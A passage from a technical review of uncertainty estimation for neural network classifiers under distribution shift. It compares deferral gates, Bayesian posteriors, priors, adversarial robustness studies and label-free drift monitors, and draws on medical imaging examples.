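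Dropout's average uncertainty did not rise on the severe cases. Its entropy was usually lower for them than for the milder cases, and its AUROC for separating the two groups was only 0.349. Many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs of moderate disease, so a network can reasonably be surer about them. At the other extreme, an ensemble trained with radial variational inference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.797, but it recognised only 54% of the severe cases, and deferring half of them raised this only to 58%.

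The best and worst methods for detecting the shift thus swapped places when used as gates. A rise in average uncertainty is a useful warning only if the shift makes the model less accurate. Rejecting every unfamiliar case would send many patients to specialists even though the network's answer was right.

Dropout's success here is limited because the test considered severe cases on their own and deferred half of them. A clinic would see severe and mild cases together and use one threshold for all. Since dropout's entropy was mostly lower on the severe cases, that threshold would probably defer fewer than half of them, and more of the severe cases the model missed could go undeferred.

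### Plain softmax confidence as a rival

A gate can use a non-Bayesian score. The simplest is the highest class probability from one ordinary network, often called softmax confidence after the function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) examined whether more elaborate scores beat it. They tested thirteen scores, twelve of them on convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier before transformers. The six image datasets included corrupted images, new places or subtypes, and new classes.

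The comparison used the area under the risk-coverage curve, or average selective risk. An AUROC for errors can mislead when methods change how the classifier is trained, because they also change which answers are wrong. A worse classifier may make more mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC even though more errors reach the user. For example, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class, had a better AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-100. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and its average selective risk was 6.7%, compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

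The table gives the average selective risk for the convolutional networks. The two dropout columns use 50 passes per image. The score is the highest averaged probability in one and mutual information in the other.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Dropout, averaged confidence | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 26.9% | 28.2% |
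| Objects and animals of new subtypes | 17.5% | 17.3% | 17.6% |
| Animals at new camera locations | 7.0% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Tissue slides from new sources | 14.3% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

Dropout with averaged confidence had a small advantage on four of the five tests. Mutual information did worse than averaged confidence on all five, which fits the earlier argument that accepting a prediction depends on its total chance of error. Jaeger and colleagues expected mutual information to do better on images from classes absent from the training data, but it did not. When they held back 40% of the animal species from training, the average selective risk was 21.8% with mutual information, 21.7% with the ordinary network's softmax confidence, and 17.5% with average member entropy, which supposedly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

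Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were useful only in narrow circumstances. One such score, the Mahalanobis distance, was among the best when the test images came from a completely different dataset. But it did worse than softmax confidence on the animals at new camera locations, where its average selective risk with a vision transformer was 17.0%, compared with 7.1% for softmax confidence. Mucsányi and colleagues later found a similar trade-off on ImageNet.

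Dropout's small advantage disappeared in the vision transformers. On the tissue slides from new sources, average selective risk was 6.3% with softmax confidence and 30.4% with dropout. On the animals at new locations, it was 7.1% with softmax confidence and 14.5% with dropout. But the two scores came from separately trained networks, and the dropout networks used a learning rate three times as high. The higher rate had worked well on familiar validation images, so dropout's higher risk may reflect less robust training more than a bad uncertainty score. An operator who chose the settings the same way would have had the same failure.

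This comparison left out deep ensembles, which have the best overall record under shift. Its conclusion that no published method beat softmax confidence across realistic failures therefore applies only to dropout and the other single-network scores. In the retinal study, the half of the Indian images that the deep ensemble accepted contained 30% of the errors, compared with 45% for the half accepted using the single network's own confidence. On severe disease, the single network did at least as well as the ensemble after deferral, though the difference was within the variation between training runs.

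Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can degrade a softmax gate even without distribution shift. A very confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and the gate then cannot rank those predictions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. Computing the probabilities with 64-bit numbers solves the problem, and temperature scaling before the conversion to probabilities largely solves it too. Some published gains over softmax confidence may come partly from this rounding.

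### Carrying a threshold over

Evidence on fixed thresholds is thinner, because most comparisons choose a new threshold for each test set or report only an average over all thresholds. Jaeger and colleagues tested one directly, using Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to find a threshold on familiar CIFAR-100 images that should keep the selective risk below 15%. On new images from the same source, the risk exceeded the limit negligibly, if at all. On corrupted images the guarantee began to fail, and the excess grew with the strength of the corruption. Thresholds certified with a smaller allowed chance of failure stayed within the limit under stronger corruption, so a stricter certificate gives some margin against mild shift. The test used ConfidNet's score, and a Bayesian score might have behaved differently.

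Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers, including ensembles, on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, with an accuracy of about 80%. They then tested them on a mixture that also contained sequences from 60 classes absent from training. A laboratory that accepts only predictions with at least 90% confidence would expect to be wrong at most 10% of the time. Even with the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of the accepted predictions were right. That figure depends on how many unfamiliar bacteria are in the mixture, which the laboratory would not know.

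The retinal results give a rough estimate of the error rate a hospital would see if it set a threshold on American images and then used it in India. Suppose the deep ensemble accepts half of the American images at that threshold, with an error rate of 2.8%. Entropy was usually lower on the Indian images, so the gate would probably accept more than half of them. The hospital should then expect an error rate between 7.6%, the rate with half of the Indian images accepted, and 12.5%, the rate with all of them accepted. That is about three to four times the rate it had planned for. It would also defer fewer images than before, which anyone monitoring only the workload could mistake for an improvement.

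A modest number of labelled images from the new setting can help even if the networks don't train on them. Band and colleagues set aside 733 Indian images and used them, together with American ones, to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate. This improved accuracy on the Indian test set. It also improved the ranking of errors, so accuracy rose more steeply as the first half of the cases went to a specialist.

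## Why the estimates can be low when the model is wrong

A more accurate posterior does not necessarily fix overconfidence on shifted data. Every Bayesian method in these comparisons uses a rough approximation of the posterior. Two studies from 2021 used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to test whether more accurate inference would help, and found that it can make predictions on shifted data worse.

### Better inference, worse predictions

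*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes drawing 720 samples from the posterior of a ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. On clean test images, the averaged samples were more accurate than a deep ensemble of 50 networks. Their confidence also separated familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.857 against the ensemble's 0.853 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, and 0.881 against 0.853 when they were photographs of house numbers. But on corrupted copies of the test images, the samples did worse than every other method in the comparison, and under strong corruption even one ordinary network beat them.

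Incomplete sampling probably doesn't explain this. Separate runs of the sampler ended up with clearly different weights, but for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, one run captured nearly the same range of values as several.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) investigates why Bayesian networks can do poorly on shifted data. A ResNet-20 with sampled weights classified 44% of the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinarily trained network. On unshifted images, it was more accurate than the ordinary network by more than five percentage points. Smaller networks showed the same pattern. On handwritten digits with added fog or altered brightness, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above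 90%.

### Dead pixels

The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, all have black corners, and a black pixel has the value zero. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weight for a corner pixel is therefore always multiplied by zero, and no training image gives any information about it. Let $v$ be such a weight and $u$ all the others. If the prior treats the two as independent, Bayes' rule gives

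$$p(u, v \mid D) \propto p(D \mid u)\, p(u)\, p(v)$$

The posterior for $v$ is just $p(v)$, the prior it started with.

Ordinary training with weight decay sets the weight to its most probable value, which is zero for a Gaussian prior centered at zero, so the pixel has no effect. A posterior sample gives the weight a random value instead, which does no harm as long as the pixel stays black. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, and noise in a new image raises 100 dead pixels to 0.5. In each sampled network, those pixels then add a random number with a standard deviation of $0.2 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ to the input of every first-layer unit.

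In a linear model, averaging over many samples would cancel these random numbers. Most networks, however, use units that output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A unit whose input was 0 before the noise had an output of 0, but with the noise its average output is 0.4, because the negative values become zero and no longer cancel the positive ones. The later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training.

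Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, of which dead pixels are a special case. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in the training data, the data determine the sum of their weights but leave the difference at its prior. Random noise breaks such relations, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. This fits the results, since the Bayesian networks had particular trouble with noise and did relatively well on rotated and shifted digits. The team also added noise to digits only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The ordinary network was very robust to this noise, but the Bayesian one was not. When the noise was added along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

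A small training set contains more of these relations by chance, and the team found that Bayesian networks can also perform worse than ordinarily trained ones when data are scarce. A hospital could have both problems. For example, if its old scanner always left a black border and the new one prints a label there, the label would activate weights that no training scan had constrained.

This is also part of why deep ensembles have done well under shift. Each member is close to a single most probable setting of the weights, with its unused weights near zero, so the ensemble benefits from not being a faithful sample of the posterior. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. This benefit depends on weight decay, because without it the unused weights stay at their random starting values.

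### Priors fitted to the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a different prior for the first layer's weights:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. $\Sigma$ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. In a direction where they never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so the sampled weights stay near zero. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

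It made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, with the largest gains on noisy images and on images from a different dataset. But on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images the Bayesian network still did worse than ordinary training, and a convolutional network on MNIST improved little until the team added another purpose-built prior. Sharpening the posterior, an earlier suggestion, helped with some kinds of noise but worsened results on other corruptions. All these tests used small networks because of the computation required.

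Bad predictions are less dangerous for a gate when their uncertainty is high. When dead pixels light up, the random weights should make the sampled networks disagree, so the gate may defer the image. However, it also defers images that an ordinary network would have classified correctly. The new prior should reduce both the errors and the disagreement, since all the samples now ignore the same pixels. This is an improvement if the pixels contain only noise, but if they contain a sign of disease that never appeared there in training, the sampled networks will all ignore it and still agree.

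### Exact inference can be confident far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, study how uncertainty can stay low where it should be high. They begin with a model that allows only two hypotheses, which give different answers for every input. Once a little data rules one out, epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including in regions without data. Although the inference is exact, the confidence is justified only if one of the two hypotheses holds in those regions.

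Neural networks allow far more than two hypotheses, but the same reasoning applies. A network's architecture and the prior over its weights together imply a prior over functions, which makes some input-output relations more probable than others before any data arrive. Uncertainty in a region without data depends on how much the functions that fit the data elsewhere still differ there. If the prior favours functions that behave alike in that region, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

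Infinitely wide networks let researchers examine this without any approximation. With a suitable prior, a Bayesian network turns into a Gaussian process as its layers grow wider, and for numerical predictions with Gaussian noise a formula gives the posterior exactly. The process depends on a kernel $k(x, x')$, which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. If the prior mean is zero, then after one noise-free observation at $x_1$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

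$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1)}$$

With the popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, covariance falls with distance, so the variance rises from 0 at the observed point to 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$, close to its prior value of 1. A gate needs this behaviour. The kernel $k(x, x') = x x'$, by contrast, allows only straight lines through the origin, so a single observation at any nonzero $x$ fixes the line and makes the variance zero everywhere.

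The kernels of common architectures don't guarantee the first behaviour. For networks with ReLU units, D'Angelo and Henning found that the prior variance changes from input to input and that the covariance doesn't measure distance. In a test with two clusters of points on a plane, such a network's uncertainty followed the data visibly less well than it did with the RBF kernel. Networks of moderate width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave similar results. The team also trained infinitely wide networks on 1,000 digit images at a time. The least uncertain clothing image in one task had much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain test digit in another. The team chose these extremes as illustrations, so the comparison doesn't show how often such an overlap would mislead a gate.

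Engineers can choose units that approximate the RBF kernel, for example by applying a cosine to each unit's input. The mathematical argument for this holds best in a few dimensions, and images have thousands. Engineers can also specify the desired uncertainty directly in the prior, but existing methods require them to define in advance the region where it should apply, which is hard to do for unfamiliar inputs.

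A prior that gives wider uncertainty can also predict less accurately. When the true function was periodic, a prior that allowed only periodic functions had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 with the RBF kernel, although the results varied a lot between runs. The periodic prior was also confident far beyond the data. A prior that contains useful knowledge about how a pattern continues will give low uncertainty there, whether or not the pattern continues.

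This evidence shows a missing guarantee, not a universal failure. The sampled ResNet-20 did recognise unfamiliar images slightly better than an ensemble.

### A prior that depends on the new input

In the usual Bayesian treatment, the posterior over the weights is fixed once training ends, so a strange new input does not change it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) lets the prior depend on the new input as well as on the training inputs. Its motivating example has the same structure as the dead pixels. One of the model's two input features never varies in training, so its coefficient cannot be separated from the model's constant term. The model should be less certain about a new case in which that feature has a different value.

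Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability of disease that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to input $x$. With two classes, their prior comes to

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x_*) \propto p_\theta(x_*)\bigl(1 - p_\theta(x_*)\bigr) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(x_i)\bigl(1 - p_\theta(x_i)\bigr)$$

Each factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and 0.0099 for a prediction of 99%. Other things being equal, the prior therefore gives weights that predict 50% for the new input about 25 times the probability of weights that predict 99%. The factors for the training inputs also favour predictions of 50%, but the training labels counteract this, and the new input has no label. The extra factor moves the prediction for the new input towards 50% if the training data leave the answer uncertain, and changes little if they already determine it.

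The posterior is now different for every new input, so a second network has to compute it at prediction time. That network must be trained on shifted inputs, which an operator rarely has in advance. Slavutsky and Blei simulate them by drawing many small random samples from the training set, each of which differs from the whole by chance. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the future data. This holds if the future inputs fall within the range the training data cover, but scans from a new device may well fall outside it.

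In a simulation with the middle of the input range missing from training, the method had the lowest calibration error of the four compared, and its uncertainty was higher in the gap. On real data, it was the most accurate in all six image tests and had the lowest or a comparable error on three numerical datasets, but these results measure its predictions, not its uncertainty. The networks were small, and the method was compared with SNGP and two other methods based on distance or density, but not with a deep ensemble. In the tests with corrupted photographs, a tenth of the training images were already corrupted. These results are not yet enough to justify choosing the method for a gate.

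### Errors that every network shares

A better prior changes how much the plausible networks differ. It cannot reveal an error that they all make. Suppose a retina is 300 micrometres thick and measurements of it have a noise variance of 100. Five networks estimate 318, 319, 320, 321 and 322. The variance of their estimates is 2, which is what an ensemble reports as epistemic uncertainty, but their average is wrong by 20. The expected squared error of one such network on a new measurement is

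$$\underbrace{100}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{20^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{disagreement}} = 502$$

More members would make the average steadier, but it would still be wrong by about 20.

Networks trained on the same data with the same architecture can make the same errors for several reasons. They all tend to learn a faulty cue in the data, as could have happened with the blanked-out livers in the study by Pritha and colleagues. If their inputs omit a relevant fact, such as a patient's earlier treatment, none of them can correct for it. A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights gives the true relation between input and answer. With more data, such a model's posterior narrows around the best available setting, even though that setting is wrong.

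A large neural network can represent almost any relation, so it may not be misspecified in this strict sense. But Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that limited data and the usual measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, still keep training from reaching the right function. They demonstrated this on a curve that oscillates sharply with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members all fit similar wrong curves, so the epistemic estimate was low. The remaining errors were fitted as noise, which made the aleatoric estimate too high.

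In the retina example, networks that made the same error throughout training would learn a noise variance of about 500 instead of 100. A gate that used total uncertainty would still be roughly right on scans like those in training. An operator who used the split between noise and epistemic uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data would attribute the errors to noise and conclude that new scans would not help. If the shared error first appears on a new scanner, neither part of the estimate includes it, because it did not occur in training.

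Jiménez and his colleagues also measured how much of the disagreement between models the estimates miss. They trained ten networks on each of 20 simulated datasets, so that both the data and the random seeds varied. The methods they tested systematically underestimated the total variation. This agrees with Jain and Bates's finding that ordinary ensembles leave out the variation due to limited data, although Jiménez and colleagues found that bootstrap ensembles fell short too. They advise users to treat any estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, and to check for shared errors separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

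### Predicting the error directly

Held-out data can also supply the uncertainty score. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, which is a model's expected loss on an input minus the loss that even a perfect model would have there. For squared error, this equals the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, estimates it as follows:

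1. Train the main model as usual.
2. Run it on labelled cases that it did not train on, and record the loss on each.
3. Train a second model to predict this loss from the input. Additional signals can help, such as the variance of an ensemble or the density of training data near the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, if there is one.

For the five retinal networks, the averaged prediction would have an expected squared error of 500 on held-out scans. Subtracting the noise leaves 400, so the shared error now counts as epistemic uncertainty. An operator who has no noise estimate can skip the subtraction. The score is then an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty if the second model is accurate. It is also closer to the total chance of error, which a gate on single predictions needs.

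Lahlou and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. To give the second model examples of failure on unfamiliar images, they trained networks on some of the CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the losses on the rest. On the house numbers, the rank correlation between the second model's score and the actual loss was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble and 0.29 for dropout. The method and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.933 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, so the gain was a modest one in ranking errors by size. The method was also better than ensembles and dropout at estimating errors in predictions of how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. Training it took about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks.

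The second model can also be wrong, because it learns from errors that someone has already labelled. A hospital with a new scanner would need labelled scans from it, or a good reason to think that the first model will fail on those scans in the same way it failed elsewhere.

### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

The estimates discussed so far can respond to unusual inputs. Concept drift may not produce any, because in its pure form it changes only the rule $p(y \mid x)$ and leaves the input distribution $p(x)$ unchanged.

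Let $S$ be any score that a computer calculates from the training data and any number of new, unlabelled inputs. Under pure drift, the new inputs come from the same distribution as before, so the score has the same distribution too. For any alarm threshold $t$,

$$P(S > t \mid \text{rule changed}) = P(S > t \mid \text{rule unchanged})$$

An alarm that sounds by chance in 5% of normal months will also sound in 5% of the months after a change. In the earlier example of a new treatment, suppose the model recommends monitoring for 600 patients a month and is wrong about 18 of them. If urgent referral becomes the right choice for another 120 of the 600, the model makes 138 errors a month, and the alarm still sounds in 5% of months.

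The same argument applies to ensembles, an exact posterior, the adaptive prior and an error predictor trained before the change. An engineer could assume that the rule drifts over time and let uncertainty grow with the age of the training data, but it would then grow at the same rate whether or not the rule had changed. Drift often comes with a change in the inputs, for example when the new treatment brings different patients to the clinic. A score may react to that change, but only labels or outside knowledge can establish that the right answers have changed.

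### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can search for inputs on which a model is both wrong and confident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model fail. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues proved that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks in a limiting case (*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2020). They assume unlimited data, a very large network, the exact posterior and a prior that favours no particular weights. All the sampled networks then agree on real images, and the loss can change only in directions that lead away from those images, where the data don't constrain the networks. For each network, another with the same posterior probability has a loss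 that slopes the opposite way. The slopes cancel when averaged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

These same directions caused the trouble with dead pixels. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns the slope at the image itself, while the harmful corruptions move the image much further from that point.

Carbone and colleagues expected much of the protection to survive in practice. In their experiments with sampled networks, accuracy on MNIST stayed at 96% to 97% under two standard attacks. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), also reported greater robustness to attacks that do not use gradients.

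Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found errors that had weakened the attacks. For example, numerical overflow had turned many gradients into zeros for reasons unrelated to the theorem. With the errors corrected, the sampled network's accuracy under the stronger attack was 2%, not 97%. In networks they trained themselves, one sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 99.3% of clean digits correctly but only 0.6% of attacked ones, compared with 1.1% of attacked ones for an ordinary network. They dispute the proof's relevance to networks of realistic size with limited data, not the proof itself. Their attacker had full access to the model, a demanding test but the usual one in this field.

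High uncertainty could still expose a successful attack. Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, deferred the most uncertain ones and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all deferral rates. Random deferral would score 50%, and the worst possible ranking would score 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, dropout and two variational methods scored 20% to 23%, so the attacked images mostly had lower uncertainty than the clean ones, even though the attack was designed only to cause errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better, but the team could run it only on simpler images. It scored 63% on digits, and 60% when the attack also aimed to lower the uncertainty. On pictures of clothing, the corresponding scores were 48% and 41%, no better than random deferral. Using epistemic instead of total uncertainty gave no advantage.

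An attacker may also leave the predictions alone and target only the uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) studied this for cases where a person or another program acts on the reported uncertainty. Its attacks changed the estimates more effectively than attacks that also had to cause a wrong prediction. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that make a gate more likely to reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones without changing any predicted label, so monitoring only the labels would not reveal them. The 2024 paper identifies only one earlier work that proposed defences.

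A certified threshold gives no protection here, because an attacker chooses the new cases. According to Feng and colleagues, after nearly a decade of research, adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs, is the only defence shown to work in tests at the usual attack strengths. Those tests measured whether the predictions stayed correct but did not check the uncertainty estimates.

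## Detecting a failing model and deciding when to retrain

One uncertain scan may just be a hard case. To decide whether to keep a model, an operator needs to know whether errors have become more common across hundreds of cases, usually before the correct answers arrive. Averaging uncertainty over a stream of inputs reduces much of the randomness in individual estimates, but it doesn't help detect errors that every network in an ensemble makes confidently, or concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

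### An alarm on average uncertainty

Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, designed a monitor for settings such as a factory where a model has replaced manual quality inspection. Worn machines, ageing sensors or new raw materials could make the model less accurate, but inspectors no longer label every product. The monitor works as follows:

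1. Run a dropout network on each new input, 50 times for a classification or 100 times for a numerical prediction.
2. Compute the entropy of the averaged classification, or the variance of the numerical predictions.
3. Pass this value to ADWIN, an algorithm that detects changes in an average.
4. If ADWIN raises an alarm, obtain labels for the latest inputs, equal to 1% of the whole stream, and retrain on them together with the original training data.

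For numerical predictions, the variance across passes estimates epistemic uncertainty. For classification, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities measures total uncertainty, so it can also rise when more inputs are ambiguous.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, dates from 2007 and is the work of Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà. It keeps a window of recent values and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, with $n_0$ in the older part and $n_1$ in the newer, the simplest version requires a difference of more than

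$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. With $\delta = 0.002$, two parts of 500 inputs each must differ by 0.17 to raise an alarm, and two parts of 5,000 each by 0.058. A small but lasting rise in uncertainty therefore takes much longer to detect than a large one.

Baier and colleagues trained each model on the first 5% of a stream. They then adjusted ADWIN's sensitivity until it found one change in the next 10%, and kept the default setting if it found none. This step needs no labels, but it doesn't check whether the change was harmful.

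They first tried the monitor on two artificial streams in which they knew when each change occurred and whether it affected the correct answers. The monitor detected every harmful change and raised no false alarms. Detection took an average of 133 inputs in one stream and 247 in the other. A detector that tests each input feature separately needed only 66 and 50 inputs, but it raised 17 and 11 false alarms, each of which would have required a round of labelling. If a network gives a feature almost no weight, a change in that feature barely affects its predictions or uncertainty, so the monitor does not flag it.

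The team then used ten real streams, including electricity prices, readings from ageing gas sensors, and insects flying past an optical sensor as the temperature changed. Because nobody knows exactly when these streams changed, the team measured how well the model predicted over each whole stream. For the eight classification streams, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. A model can't raise it by always choosing the most common class. The average across those streams was 0.31 without retraining, 0.45 with evenly spaced retraining, and 0.49 with equally frequent retraining after alarms.

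Retraining when the alarms fired worked better than retraining at even intervals on all ten streams, so the timing of the alarms was informative. But about four fifths of the average improvement in classification came from retraining at all, and only a fifth came from the timing. The monitor also reduces labeling less than its description suggests. On the gas-sensor stream it triggered 39 retrainings, which would require labels for up to 39% of the data.

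### Bayesian scores and plain entropy

Those tests estimated uncertainty only with dropout. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (Winter, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) compared dropout with four other methods on seven of the same streams. The other methods were an ensemble of three networks, SWAG, the softmax entropy of an ordinary network, and a variant of the ordinary network that switches off its weaker internal signals. ADWIN monitored the entropy of the prediction in every case. The table gives the Matthews coefficient for four of the five methods, first without retraining and then with retraining after alarms. The last row is calculated from all seven streams.

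| Stream | Ordinary network | Dropout | Ensemble | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.273, 0.455 | 0.256, 0.460 | 0.245, 0.492 | 0.299, 0.460 |
| Electricity prices | 0.178, 0.424 | 0.198, 0.421 | 0.183, 0.405 | 0.191, 0.419 |
| Buildings in webcam images | 0.532, 0.537 | 0.534, 0.553 | 0.505, 0.527 | 0.520, 0.540 |
| Insects, gradual warming | 0.087, 0.241 | 0.100, 0.238 | 0.081, 0.241 | 0.100, 0.301 |
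| Insects, gradual and sudden changes | 0.304, 0.530 | 0.307, 0.525 | 0.308, 0.518 | 0.299, 0.445 |
| Average of seven streams | 0.28, 0.42 | 0.29, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.42 | 0.29, 0.43 |

Retraining helped on every stream, but the choice of uncertainty estimate made almost no difference on average. The ordinary network's entropy did as well as the Bayesian scores, and the ensemble took more than twice as long to run. SWAG was much better calibrated than the other methods on six of the seven streams, but its alarms were no better overall. ADWIN responds only to a change in the average, so a network that is always overconfident by the same amount can still trigger it at the right time.

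Every method used the entropy of its final prediction, so these results concern total uncertainty. A monitor based on mutual information might behave differently, although mutual information had no advantage in the comparisons on single inputs. The networks were small, with three to five layers, and the team chose settings such as the number of dropout passes on the same streams.

Winter and colleagues also tested whether the timing of SWAG's alarms mattered by retraining the same number of times at even intervals. The alarms did clearly better on the gas, electricity and suddenly changing insect streams. Even spacing did better on two other insect streams, with 0.483 against 0.445 for the mixture of gradual and sudden changes, and 0.344 against 0.302 for repeated gradual warming. Over all seven streams, the average was 0.29 without retraining, 0.41 with even spacing and 0.43 with alarms.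 Even spacing therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the alarms' gain, although it relied on the alarms to set the number of retrainings.

An operator would also struggle to set the alarm's sensitivity, $\delta$, in advance, because the values in this study ranged from 0.1 to $10^{-20}$ depending on the stream. In practice, $\delta$ has to be tuned and does not guarantee a false-alarm probability. ADWIN's formula assumes independent values, which successive sensor readings rarely are, and nobody could verify a probability as small as $10^{-20}$.

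One existing tool for this kind of monitoring, DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, may miss drift if the model stays confident while making wrong predictions, according to its documentation. The documentation also recommends comparing new data with familiar cases that the model did not train on. Models are usually more confident about their own training data, so a comparison with those data could raise an alarm even if nothing had changed.

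### Disagreement in a small batch

A monitor can look for something more specific than a rise in average uncertainty. If a plausible alternative network fits the old data but often contradicts the deployed one on new data, the old data no longer settle the answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It uses a network with a variational Bayesian last layer, which gives a distribution over the class scores for each input:

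1. Train the network on labelled data as usual.
2. Take a batch of $m$ familiar inputs held out from training. Draw 5,000 sets of class scores for each input, convert every set to probabilities, and pick a label at random according to those probabilities.
3. For each of the 5,000 draws, calculate the share of the batch on which the picked label $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ differs from the network's averaged prediction $\bar{y}_i$. Record the highest share:

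$$\phi = \max_{k}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\bigr]$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 familiar batches, and set the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded values.
5. In use, compute the same number for each batch of $m$ new inputs, and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

Suppose the highest disagreement is at most 9 scans in 90% of familiar 20-scan batches. A new batch with a highest disagreement of 12 would then raise an alarm. The check doesn't need labels for the new data, and the operator doesn't have to keep the training set, which may contain private medical records.

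The random choice of labels in step 2 compensates for a weakness of Bayesian last layers. Samples from the last layer alone mostly agreed with the averaged prediction because they shared the same earlier layers. However, choosing labels at random also mixes in aleatoric uncertainty. If every sample gives an ambiguous scan a 50% chance of disease, about half the picked labels will differ from the prediction. A batch with many ambiguous scans can therefore set off the alarm even though more training data would not make them clearer.

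The main competing method was Detectron, a 2023 method that also looks for disagreement. It trains networks to contradict the deployed model on the new batch while still agreeing with it on the training data. This searches more thoroughly than sampling a last layer, but it requires the training data and further training during deployment. The comparison also included a deep ensemble, whose monitor tested whether the distribution of entropy had changed.

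The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on data where the model did worse. The heart-disease patients came from different hospitals than the training patients, the photographs were a newly collected set resembling CIFAR-10, and the tissue slides came from a new hospital. Each cell gives the rates for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Task | Deep ensemble | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
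| Heart disease | 13%, 32%, 64% | 24%, 57%, 82% | 38%, 25%, 69% |
| New photographs | 33%, 52%, 68% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
| Tissue slides | 14%, 26%, 82% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

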